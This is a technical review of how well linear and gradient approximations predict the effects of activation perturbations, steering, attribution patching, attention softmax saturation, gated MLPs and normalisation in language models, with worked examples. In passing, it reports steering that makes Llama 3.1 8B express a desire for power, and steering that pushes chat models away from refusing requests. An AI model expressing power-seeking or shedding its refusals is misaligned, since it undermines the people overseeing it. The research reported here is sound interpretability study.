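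Plateaus seem to occur only around activations that the model produces itself. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found none around artificial activations built from sparse autoencoder features, even when these shared several statistical properties with real activations.

One proposed explanation is error correction. If features overlap in the stream, the model has to suppress the resulting interference without suppressing the features themselves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this with pairs of candidate feature directions, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They measured the angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ at which rotating towards each direction pushes the change in a late layer past a threshold, and the angle $\alpha$ for mixtures of the two. If $\varphi$ sets the mixture, the angles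 roughly satisfy

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If the response is linear and the two directions have perpendicular effects, the squared lengths of the effects add up and $p$ is 2. In Gemma-2-9B, $p$ averaged 2.42 for the candidate features and 2.03 for random directions. The result for candidate features held in five other models. With $p = 2.42$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a sine about 6% larger than either direction alone, so this departure from linearity is consistent but modest. The researchers acknowledge that plateaus could also come from a general robustness learned in training, or from a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the region where real ones lie.

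### What a flat start in KL divergence means

A plateau in KL divergence can appear even if the logits respond perfectly linearly. Suppose a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon w$ to the logits, where $w$ is a fixed vector. The divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $p'$ is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p') = \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\varepsilon w}\right] - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_p[w] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(w)$$

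The terms proportional to $\varepsilon$ cancel, so the curve always starts flat. For two tokens with equal initial probabilities, the divergence depends on the change in the gap between their logits as follows:

| Change in the gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 3.31 |

A linear response thus produces a KL curve that stays near zero and then rises almost in a straight line. Lee and Heimersheim describe their KL curves this way, so the curves alone are not evidence of nonlinearity. Where KL is quadratic, the 70-fold range of sensitivities corresponds to only about an 8-fold range in the logits. Cosine distance is also quadratic for small changes. In Luick's measurements, it grew with the square of $\varepsilon$ while the length of the change grew in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

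The 40-degree plateau in GPT-2 Small is harder to dismiss. If the logits moved in proportion to the distance the stream travels, the KL divergence at 40 degrees would already be about half of its value at 60 degrees. The curve stays near zero up to 40 degrees and then climbs steeply, so it is flatter at first than proportional movement would produce. The difference between real and artificial activations also remains, though a difference in KL alone could mean only that the model is less sensitive around real activations.

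Squaring does not affect the results of Janiak and colleagues, because they measured the distance between final streams and the difference between two logits. Both would rise in a straight line if the response were linear. The same is true of Shinkle and Heimersheim's curves, which also use distances. Squaring does not affect the exponent $p$ either, because $p$ depends on the angles at which different mixtures reach the same threshold, and those angles would stay the same if the response were squared.

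Plateaus are therefore real, but they are consistent with the measurements of a linear range. Suppose the output makes 10% of its total change over the first 45% of a path, 80% over the next 10%, and the last 10% over the remaining 45%. A small step from the start has a linear effect with a slope of about 0.22. Applied to the whole path, this slope predicts 22% of the true change. The derivative would therefore match the effect of small perturbations but greatly underestimate the effect of patching in the whole activation.

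### Predicting the effect of full-size changes

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from corrupted inputs. It moves the internal state from its clean value towards its corrupted one, and tests first-order predictions on the same examples at a quarter of the full change and at the full change. At a quarter, the predictions closely matched the true change in the logits. At the full change, they were much worse for examples in which the model failed to recover. The errors for these examples were about twice as large as for the others at a quarter of the change. At the full change, the paper gives the ratio as about 4 in one place and about 8 in another.

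The study attributes the growing ratio to curvature, but the ratio would stay constant if the errors in both groups grew with the square of the step. Its growth suggests either higher-order terms or a boundary that only the failed examples cross. Such a boundary would be consistent with the stable regions.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used the first-order approximation to predict when rewording a multiple-choice question would make a model switch from the correct answer to a wrong one. For each wrong option, it divided the predicted drop in the correct answer's lead over that option by the lead itself. A ratio above 1 means the wrong option should overtake the correct one. Halfway through a Qwen model, almost no ratios were above 1.

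The ratio was not much better as a ranking. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failure above a random non-failure, was 0.683, where guessing gives 0.5. The original lead alone reached 0.869. The ratio already contains the lead, so multiplying by the derivative made the prediction worse. The approximation used a single position, while rewording changes many, so the result rules out only this version of the method. A predictor using the lead and the size of the mid-layer change rose to an AUROC of 0.907 when it also included the measured growth of that change between the middle and the end of the model.

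### Steering at growing strength

Steering allows an experimenter to increase a perturbation without limit, and at the far end the response becomes simple again. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write the logits under steering with strength $\alpha$ as

$$z(\alpha) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_l + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is everything that the later layers add. These layers read only normalised vectors, so however large $\alpha$ becomes, their inputs keep a limited size. $R(\alpha)$ is therefore bounded, while $\alpha v$ grows without limit. If $v$ has length 1 and $R$ has a length of at most 50, $R$ can outweigh $\alpha v$ when $\alpha$ is 10, but it is at most 5% as long when $\alpha$ is 1,000. In the limit,

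$$z(\alpha) \to W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$$

When the steering vector $v$ is large enough to dominate the residual stream, the output is the logit lens applied to $v$ alone. The prompt no longer matters, and making $v$ stronger does not change the logits. The first-order approximation instead predicts that the logits keep changing at a constant rate as $v$ gets stronger.

The final normalisation alone can produce this effect. We can see this by adding $\alpha(1, 1)$ directly to the final stream (7, 1) from the earlier example, where the gap between "Rome" and "Paris" was 2.6.

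| Strength | True gap | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1.09 | −19.0 |
| No limit | 1 | No limit |

The Jacobian is accurate for weak steering, and the direct path is accurate for extremely strong steering. Useful strengths usually lie in between, where the model has changed its behaviour but still responds to the prompt, and neither approximation is guaranteed to be accurate there.

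Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analysed a simplified model without normalisation or later layers, whose logits are exactly linear in the steering strength $\alpha$. The probabilities of most tokens still rise to a peak and then fall as $\alpha$ increases. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and −2, and steering raises them by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of $\alpha$. The second token's probability rises from 27% at $\alpha = 0$ to 58% at $\alpha = 2$, then falls back to 27% at $\alpha = 4$ because the third token overtakes it. A probability that rises and then falls is therefore not evidence that the logits respond nonlinearly.

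In the same model, weak steering increases the average prediction loss in proportion to $\alpha^2$. As with the KL divergence, this is because the logits change linearly with $\alpha$ and the loss has zero slope at $\alpha = 0$.

Tests of these predictions covered eleven language models and twelve concepts. The loss was U-shaped around a steering strength of zero and levelled off at high strengths, as the limit implies. At a strength of 200, steering towards "joy" made words such as "happiness" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens. The probability that a response expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but in some cases strong steering made the model produce punctuation instead.

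### Averaging the derivative along the path

Integrated gradients account for changes in slope between the original and the perturbed state by averaging the derivative along the straight line between them. If $g(h)$ is the gradient of an output score $M$ at $h$, then

$$M(h + v) - M(h) = \int_0^1 g(h + tv) \cdot v \; dt$$

This equation is exact for any smooth score. It also holds for ReLU, whose slope jumps at a single point. In the two-block example, the neuron switches off halfway, so the average slope is 1.5 instead of the initial 2. Using this average gives the correct change.

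Integrated gradients are useful for dividing the total effect of a perturbation among components, though a single run with the perturbation is enough to measure the total itself. If $v$ is a sum of changes $v_i$ in different heads or neurons, replacing $v$ with $v_i$ in the dot product with the gradient, while still integrating along the full $v$, gives each component's share. These shares add up to the true total.

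The share that integrated gradients assign to a component can still differ from the effect of changing that component alone. Suppose the score is $p \cdot q$ and both factors fall from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients assign each factor 0.5 of the total fall of 1, but setting either factor to zero alone also lowers the score by 1. The ordinary derivatives predict each separate effect correctly here, but their predictions add up to a fall of 2. To get the exact effect of one component with integrated gradients, we need a path along which only that component changes.

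In practice, the gradient is sampled at a few points along the path, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. This works well if the slope changes gradually. In the plateau example, where 80% of the change happens in the middle tenth of the path, five samples at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 all fall outside the jump and give 22% of the true change. With samples at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, one falls inside the jump and the estimate is 178%. Twenty evenly spaced samples, each in the middle of its interval, give the correct total.

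*When Attribution Patching Lies* found that splitting each patch into five steps barely helped on factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. A narrow boundary between stable regions may explain this. Replacing a random token in such a prompt could move the residual stream into a different region, and five steps might be too few to locate the jump.

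## How attention breaks the linear prediction

A perturbation changes both what a later attention head copies from each position and how much weight the head gives to each position. The first effect is linear if the attention weights stay fixed. The second passes through a softmax and can be far from linear.

### The value route and the query-key route

Let $x_s$ be the normalised stream at position $s$, and suppose a perturbation changes it by $\delta_s$. The head's attention pattern at position $t$ then changes from $A_{t,s}$ to $A_{t,s} + \Delta A_{t,s}$, and its output changes by

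$$W_O W_V \Big[\sum_s A_{t,s}\,\delta_s + \sum_s \Delta A_{t,s}\,x_s + \sum_s \Delta A_{t,s}\,\delta_s\Big]$$

The first sum is the value route, which is exactly linear in $\delta$. The second is the query-key route, in which the head applies new weights to the old content. The third is a cross term, the product of the two changes.

Freezing the attention pattern keeps only the first sum. The first-order approximation also keeps the linear part of the second sum, replacing the true $\Delta A$ with a linear estimate from the pattern's derivative. It drops the cross term and any curvature in $\Delta A$.

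Suppose a head gives "Colosseum" a weight of 0.8, the content there would add 5 to the logit of "Rome" at a weight of 1, and the other positions contribute nothing. The head then adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the logit. If a perturbation lowers the 5 to 3 and the weight to 0.5, the head adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

| Term | Calculation | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Value route | 0.8 · (−2) | −1.6 |
| Query-key route | (−0.3) · 5 | −1.5 |
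| Cross term | (−0.3) · (−2) | +0.6 |
| Total | 1.5 − 4 | −2.5 |

Without the cross term, the prediction is −3.1, even though the change in the weight is exactly right here.

The attention pattern is computed from scores, which are also products. The score between two positions is $q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}$, where $q_t$ is the query, $k_s$ is the key and $d$ is their number of entries. If a perturbation changes both the query and the key, the change in the score also includes a cross term. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the query and key are single numbers. An input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, so their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but the derivative predicts a fall of 360 because it counts the input once through the query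 and once through the key.

Their correction halves the derivative of such products, which correctly predicts the effect of removing the input. It doesn't help with every change, though. Doubling the input to 6 raises the product by 540, but the ordinary derivative predicts 360 and the halved one only 180.

### Where the softmax derivative fails

If $p$ is the vector of attention weights at one position, the derivative of the weights with respect to the scores is the matrix

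$$\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\mathsf T}$$

Raising the score of position $j$ therefore raises its weight $p_j$ at a rate of $p_j(1-p_j)$ and lowers the weight of each other position $k$ at a rate of $p_j p_k$. With only two positions, the weight $p$ of the first depends on the gap between the scores, and its slope with respect to that gap is $p(1-p)$.

| Change | Slope at the start | Predicted change in weight | True change in weight |
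|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores, first one raised by 4 | 0.25 | +1 (from 0.5 to 1.5) | +0.482 (from 0.5 to 0.982) |
| Gap of 6, closed to 0 | 0.0025 | −0.015 (from 0.9975 to 0.983) | −0.4975 (from 0.9975 to 0.5) |

In the first case, the derivative predicts an impossible weight of 1.5. In the second, the head is saturated, meaning it gives almost all its weight to one position, so a small change in the scores has almost no effect. The actual effect of closing the gap is about 34 times what the derivative predicts.

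The second error, an underestimate, is more troublesome for anyone searching for important components. If the attended position adds 5 to a logit and the other adds nothing, closing the gap between their attention scores lowers the logit by about 2.5, but the derivative predicts a drop of 0.07. A researcher who ranks components by their gradients would therefore miss the query that keeps this head attending to the first position. They would notice an overestimate when they actually patched the component.

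### AtP\* and later corrections

*AtP*, by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with this error in attribution patching, the first-order estimate of activation patching. Their method, AtP\*, calculates the softmax exactly and uses derivatives only after it. To estimate the effect of patching a query, it combines the query from the other prompt with the keys of the original run, which gives a patched pattern $A'$. The estimated change in the output score $M$ is

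$$\sum_s (A'_{t,s} - A_{t,s})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{t,s}}$$

In the saturated example, the change in weight is now −0.4975 instead of −0.015, and the estimate is the correct −2.5. Patching a key takes more work because every later position may attend to it, so the method adds up the changes in all those positions' attention patterns. An efficient version handles all queries and keys with less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

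Kramár and colleagues tested this by giving Pythia-12B the city Barcelona and asking for the country. They took the replacement activations from a prompt about Beijing. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low. Patching these often changed an attention weight greatly, as we would expect if saturation were the cause. Most of the improvement in ranking attention components came from recomputing the softmax.

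The other part of AtP\* deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the derivative overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, twenty times too small. AtP\* repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through one layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. This recovered a few important neurons, but the benefit shrank when results were averaged over many prompts. The AtP\* paper recommends ordinary attribution patching for neurons in that setting.

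Their evaluation tests how the method ranks candidates, not whether the estimated sizes are right, because they assume that researchers will check the top candidates by real patching. The exact step also covers only the patched head's own softmax. A change made to the stream in the middle of a model passes through many later heads, and the method still treats their softmaxes as linear.

Later methods disagree about what to do with the softmax:

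- Jafari and colleagues hold the attention weights constant in the backward pass, so that the contributions of a head's inputs add up to its output. Edin and colleagues object that ignoring the weights can discard crucial information.
- Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, average gradients along a path chosen to avoid saturated regions. They report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful to the model's behaviour than those from existing methods.
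- Edin and colleagues flatten the pattern in the backward pass by dividing the scores by 2 before computing the softmax derivative.

The third method addresses a form of saturation that involves several positions. If $g_j$ is the derivative of a logit $z$ with respect to the weight at position $j$, its derivative with respect to the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = p_j \sum_{k \ne j} p_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

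This is close to zero if all the positions with substantial weight have the same value. Suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, while a third has a weight near 0 and a value of 0. Lowering one of the first two scores shifts weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Lowering both far enough shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

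On a benchmark for finding circuits, the full method had an average score of 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary gradients and 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients. But the full method also halves the derivatives of products and freezes the normalisation divisors. In a separate test on input tokens, removing either of these usually did more damage than removing the softmax change, so the softmax change probably explains only a small part of the gain.

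*When Attribution Patching Lies* considers such corrections too local. It proposes a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, and applies a second-order correction only to components with high scores. In the softmax example with the saturated head, the score is about 3, a clear warning, although adding the second-order term only changes the prediction from −0.015 to −0.059. For the head with equal attention scores, the second derivative is exactly zero, so the reliability score is also zero and gives no warning that the estimate is twice the true effect.

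Averaging the derivative along the path works better for a single softmax. Dividing the path from a gap of 6 to a gap of 0 into five equal intervals and sampling the derivative at the middle of each gives an estimated change of −0.4977, which is almost exactly right.

### How a change reaches other positions

The value route carries $W_O W_V \delta_s$ from the perturbed position $s$ to a later position $t$, multiplied by the attention weight, so a head with a near-zero weight from $t$ to $s$ passes on almost nothing. The perturbation can also change the key at $s$ and so increase that weight. The query at $t$ stays the same in the first attention layer after the perturbation, but by later layers the stream at $t$ has changed too, so its queries, keys and values all change.

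Because the attention weights sum to 1, changing the key at one position also changes how much the head takes from the others. Suppose the weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a perturbation raises the first position's score by 1. The weights become 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, so the head takes 46% less from each of the two unperturbed positions.

Steering usually adds the same vector at many positions, which removes part of this effect. If the vector adds $r_q$ to every query and $r_k$ to every key, the new score, before division by $\sqrt{d}$, is

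$$(q_t + r_q)\cdot(k_s + r_k) = q_t \cdot k_s + q_t \cdot r_k + r_q \cdot k_s + r_q \cdot r_k$$

The terms $q_t \cdot r_k$ and $r_q \cdot r_k$ are the same for every position $s$ that the head could attend to. Adding a constant to all of a softmax's inputs doesn't change its output, so only $r_q \cdot k_s$ can change the attention pattern. *DISCO* (2025) similarly proves that, when steering inside a head, adding one vector to all keys leaves attention unchanged, while adding one to the queries shifts weight towards positions whose keys align with that vector.

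For instance, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If $r_q \cdot k_s$ is −1 for the first position and +1 for the second, the scores become 1 and 2 and the weights swap.

The cancellation for keys is only approximate in most models. Normalisation divides the steering vector by a different number at each position. Many models, including Llama, also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so a vector added before the rotation shifts the scores at different positions by different amounts. If the experimenter steers only the generated tokens, the prompt's keys do not shift.

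### Steering that redirects attention

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied steering that changes the attention pattern. They steered the queries directly, which leaves the keys and values of the same layer unchanged. A prediction that freezes the attention pattern would therefore give exactly zero change in that layer's output. Yet this steering does change behaviour, for example by making Llama 3.1 8B express a desire for power.

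On ordinary tasks, fewer than 30 tokens in a context of about 250 receive 80% of a head's attention. Steering at a high strength reduced the attention on these tokens by at least a tenth in 31% of the measured cases, where each case is one head at one generated token. The model then overlooked information in the prompt. When a question gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip, the steered model replied that the cost was not provided. In 11 of 100 arithmetic problems, it wrongly said that information was missing, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%.

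For two positions $j$ and $k$, the steering vector changes the difference between their scores by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r_q \cdot (k_j - k_k)$$

where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Luo and colleagues first tried removing the directions along which keys vary most, so that the pattern would barely change. This protected the model's other abilities but removed most of the steering effect. They then removed only the directions that separate the important tokens from the rest, and only in the 20% of heads most at risk. Attention can still move among the important tokens.

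With this method, called key-orthogonal projection, the model answered 70% of the arithmetic problems correctly, and its answers expressed almost as much desire for power as before. The share of cases that lost a tenth of their attention on important tokens fell from 31% to 10%.

A weaker steering vector would also do less damage, so they tested one shrunk to the same length as the projected one in the chosen heads. Both worked about equally well for steering towards truthful answers (64.5 and 64.1). But average accuracy on two unrelated benchmarks was 36.4% with the shrunken vector and 62.6% with the projected one. The direction in which steering moves attention therefore matters as well as the size of the change.

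The problem gets worse as the text gets longer. When the model had to find one fact in a 16,000-token text, it succeeded 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with the projection.

A vector added to the residual stream can also act mainly through the value vectors. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three chat models towards or away from refusing requests. At each generated token, they first ran the model without steering and saved its attention patterns, then ran it again with steering, using the saved patterns. Freezing all the patterns reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, while freezing the value vectors instead reduced it by 64%.

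This is good evidence that a frozen pattern can preserve most of the effect of a large perturbation, but it covers only one behaviour, the one the vector was meant to change. Redirected attention may contribute little to that behaviour and still harm performance on other tasks, which Cheng and colleagues did not measure with frozen patterns.

### How much depends on the token alone

If attention contributed little, we could predict each block's effect on a token from that token's own stream. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, tested how accurate such predictions are. For each token, Yoo found the 64 most similar streams at the same depth and fitted a linear map from them to the corresponding streams after the next block. The map's prediction is the per-token part of the update, and the prediction error is the remainder.

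The predicted update pointed in almost the same direction as the real one. For many tokens, the remainder was at more than 60 degrees to the predicted update. Yoo then replaced the real stream with the per-token prediction, ran the later blocks and measured the KL divergence in the output. The rank correlation between the relative size of the remainder and this divergence was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2.

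The high correlations are less surprising than they look, because replacing the stream with the prediction subtracts the remainder, and subtracting a larger vector generally changes the output more. The experiment would need to compare the remainder with other vectors of the same length to show that the remainder is especially important. The correlation also fell to 0.06 among the tokens with the largest errors.

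The remainder also does not isolate attention. It includes any nonlinear response to the token's own stream that the map fails to capture, and the map can absorb information from other positions if similar streams tend to occur in similar contexts. Two Mamba models, which have no attention, showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.87. Yoo therefore treats the remainder as a property of the chosen kind of map. A large remainder is a sign that a linear map of the token's own stream is inadequate, but it does not show which mechanism is responsible.

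### When to freeze the pattern

Freezing the attention pattern is reasonable if the perturbation hardly changes the differences between scores. If no score at a position changes by more than $\varepsilon$, every attention weight stays within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of its old value. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no weight changes by more than about 11%, but with $\varepsilon = 1$, a weight could become about seven times as large.

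A larger change in the scores can also be harmless. A saturated head whose score gap shrinks from 10 to 6 still puts a weight of 0.998 on its highest-scoring position. If the attended positions have nearly the same values, moving weight between them has little effect on the output. But freezing the attention weights is risky when the answer depends on which earlier token a head selects, as in finding a fact in a long text, or when the perturbation replaces a whole activation with one from another prompt.

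A direct check takes three runs: the original, a perturbed run, and a perturbed run with every attention pattern frozen at its original values. If the perturbation raises a logit by 2.0 normally and by 1.8 with frozen patterns, changes in attention account for the remaining 0.2. The comparison has to use the intended perturbation strength, because a pattern that barely changes under a weak perturbation can change sharply under a strong one. It should also include outputs that the perturbation is not supposed to affect.

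A good match between these runs justifies only freezing the attention pattern, since the other layers still respond nonlinearly in both. Attention must also be free to change in the perturbed run, unlike in the perturbation tests of attribution graphs. Similar readouts from the frozen-pattern version of the Jacobian lens are not evidence that freezing is safe, because they don't measure the effect of a finite change. If the runs disagree, the experimenter can unfreeze one layer's patterns at a time to find where changes in attention begin to matter.

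## How MLP layers and normalisation break the linear prediction

Later layers can respond nonlinearly to a perturbation even when every attention pattern is frozen. Their MLP neurons apply nonlinear activation functions, and normalisation divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the perturbation.

### When a neuron's response is nearly straight

A neuron with input vector $w$ receives $a = w \cdot x$ from the normalised stream $x$. If a perturbation changes $x$ by $\delta$, the neuron's input changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The first-order approximation replaces the activation function $f$ with its tangent at $a$, which gives an error of roughly

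$$\tfrac{1}{2} f''(a)\,(w \cdot \delta)^2$$

The error is small if the input barely changes or if the curve is almost straight around $a$. SiLU bends most at zero and is nearly straight beyond about 5 in either direction. If a neuron's input falls from 5 to 3, the tangent predicts a drop of 2.05 in the output, close to the true drop of 2.11. If the input rises from −5 to 2, the tangent predicts a change of −0.19, but the output rises by 1.80 because the curve bends upward between those two points.

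The approximation therefore misses the response of neurons that a perturbation switches on and overstates the response of neurons that the perturbation switches off, as in the two-block ReLU example. These errors can cancel or add up across a layer's thousands of neurons.

### Gated neurons multiply two changes

In a gated MLP layer, each neuron multiplies $\phi(a_g)$ by $a_u$, where $a_g = W_g x$ and $a_u = W_u x$ are its two weighted sums and $\phi$ is usually SiLU. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive the layer's response to a small change $\delta$ in its input:

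$$W_d\left[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g\,\delta) \;+\; \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\delta)\right]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and $W_d$ contains the neurons' output vectors. The first term gives the effect of changing the gate while $a_u$ stays fixed, and the second gives the effect of changing $a_u$ while the gate stays fixed. Adila and colleagues leave out second-order terms and use the formula to compare steering with fine-tuning.

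For a single neuron, the exact change is

$$\phi(a_g)\,\Delta a_u + a_u\,\Delta\phi + \Delta\phi\,\Delta a_u$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the true change in the gate's output. The approximation drops the last term and estimates $\Delta\phi$ from the tangent. Suppose $a_g = 1$ and $a_u = 2$, and a perturbation raises both by 1.

| Part of the change | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $a_u$ changes, gate fixed | 0.731 · 1 | 0.731 |
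| Gate changes along its tangent, $a_u$ fixed | 2 · 0.928 | 1.855 |
| Curvature of the gate | 2 · 0.103 | 0.206 |
| Product of the two changes | 1.031 · 1 | 1.031 |
| True change | | 3.823 |

The first two rows give the first-order prediction, 2.586, which misses about a third of the true change. Most of the missing part comes from the product, not from the gate's curvature.

A gated MLP layer multiplies two sums computed from its input, so its response is nonlinear even where the gate's activation function is linear. In that case, a perturbation that doubles both sums quadruples the output, an increase of 300%, while the linear approximation predicts 200%. A ReLU layer without gates responds exactly linearly until some neuron switches on or off, but a gated layer has no such range.

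Jaca and colleagues measured the activations that multiply $W_g\delta$ and $W_u\delta$ in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both sets of activations grow towards the last layers, and so does the factor by which the MLP layer stretches a small change. The result also held in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini.

### Two perturbations that only work together

Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input of −1, so its output is 0. Two perturbations, perhaps from different heads, each raise the input by 0.7.

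| Perturbation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| First only | −0.3 | 0 |
| Second only | −0.3 | 0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neither perturbation has an effect through this neuron by itself, but together they switch it on. An experimenter who patches components one at a time would conclude that neither matters here. Separate effects can also overstate the joint effect. If the input starts at 0.5 and each perturbation lowers it by 0.5, either one alone reduces the output from 0.5 to 0, and adding the second changes nothing. The separate effects add up to −1, but the joint effect is −0.5.

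For a smooth score, the leading interaction between changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ in two components is $\delta_1^{\mathsf T} H_{12}\,\delta_2$, where $H_{12}$ contains the second derivatives that involve both. *When Attribution Patching Lies* omits these terms because they do not affect a ranking of components patched separately, although they do affect estimates for a whole circuit. The number of terms grows with the square of the number of components, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs. ReLU has a second derivative of zero at −1, so even calculating every term would miss the interaction in the table, which appears only in a run with both perturbations.

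### How much nonlinearity a whole layer uses

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced MLP layers with linear maps, one layer at a time. Each map, which included a constant term, was the best linear fit for predicting the layer's outputs from its inputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh measured how much each replacement increased perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so a 1% increase corresponds to about 0.01 nats of added loss.

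| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first MLP layer with a linear map makes the model fail, while replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 reduces performance by less than 4%. The need for nonlinearity also varies across tokens. In GPT-2 models, a simple classifier that chose between the linear map and the original layer for each token could use the linear map for 25% to 56% of tokens, with a performance loss below 1%.

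Whether a linear map can replace the real layer for a given token depends on the context. Balogh listed the words for which the linear map harmed predictions most in one set of Wikipedia articles, then tested those words in other articles. The correlation between the harm in the two sets was only 0.04. Researchers therefore cannot list words for which a linear prediction is safe.

These results are encouraging for linear approximations, but they do not test perturbations. A linear map fitted to ordinary activations can differ from the layer's derivative, and a steering vector may push the input outside the range of the fit. Replacing a layer with a linear map may also do little harm because the layer contributes little to the prediction.

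### The derivative of normalisation

Apart from constants and learned scales, RMSNorm divides the stream $h$ by its length $r = \lVert h \rVert$. Adding a small $v$ changes $r^2 = h \cdot h$ by about $2\,h \cdot v$, and so changes $r$ by $(h \cdot v)/r$. The quotient rule then gives

$$\Delta\!\left(\frac{h}{r}\right) \approx \frac{v}{r} - \frac{h}{r^2}\cdot\frac{h \cdot v}{r} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{h h^{\mathsf T}}{r^2}\right)v$$

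The matrix in brackets removes the part of $v$ that points along the stream and keeps the rest, which the factor $1/r$ then shrinks.

If $v$ points exactly along the stream, the result is zero. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove this more directly in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. Multiplying the stream by any positive number does not change the normalised stream, so the derivative in that direction must be zero. Lengthening the final stream therefore changes no logit. Real models add a tiny constant to the divisor, which makes these results very slightly inexact.

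A mid-layer change parallel to the stream vector can still affect later layers, because the skip connection keeps the extra length. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 5). The layer after that receives (10, 5), which normalises to (0.89, 0.45). If an experimenter first doubles the stream to (20, 0), the next layer receives the same normalised input and again adds (0, 5), but the layer after that now receives (20, 5), which normalises to (0.97, 0.24). Doubling the stream has almost halved the contribution of the added vector to the normalised input.

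The factor $1/r$ dilutes a fixed vector as the stream grows. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the stream's average length in Llama 3.2 1B rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31, apparently counting attention and MLP layers separately. A vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream would therefore change the normalised input about 100 times less at layer 31 than at layer 0.

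The effect of a perturbation does not necessarily shrink with depth, though, because the weight matrices after each normalisation can amplify what the normalisation has shrunk. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) leaves open whether the shrinking or the amplification is stronger over many layers of a trained model.

### A perturbation as long as the stream

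Now suppose the stream is $(r, 0)$ and we add $v = (0, r)$, a vector of the same length at right angles to it. The derivative predicts that the normalised stream changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). But the perturbed stream is $(r, r)$, which has length $\sqrt{2}\,r$ and normalises to about (0.707, 0.707). Both components are about 29% smaller than predicted, including the first, which was predicted to stay at 1.

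For other lengths, if $v$ is $t$ times as long as the stream, the normalised stream is $(1, t)/\sqrt{1 + t^2}$.

| Length of $v$ relative to the stream | Predicted new component | True new component | True old component (predicted: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.0995 |

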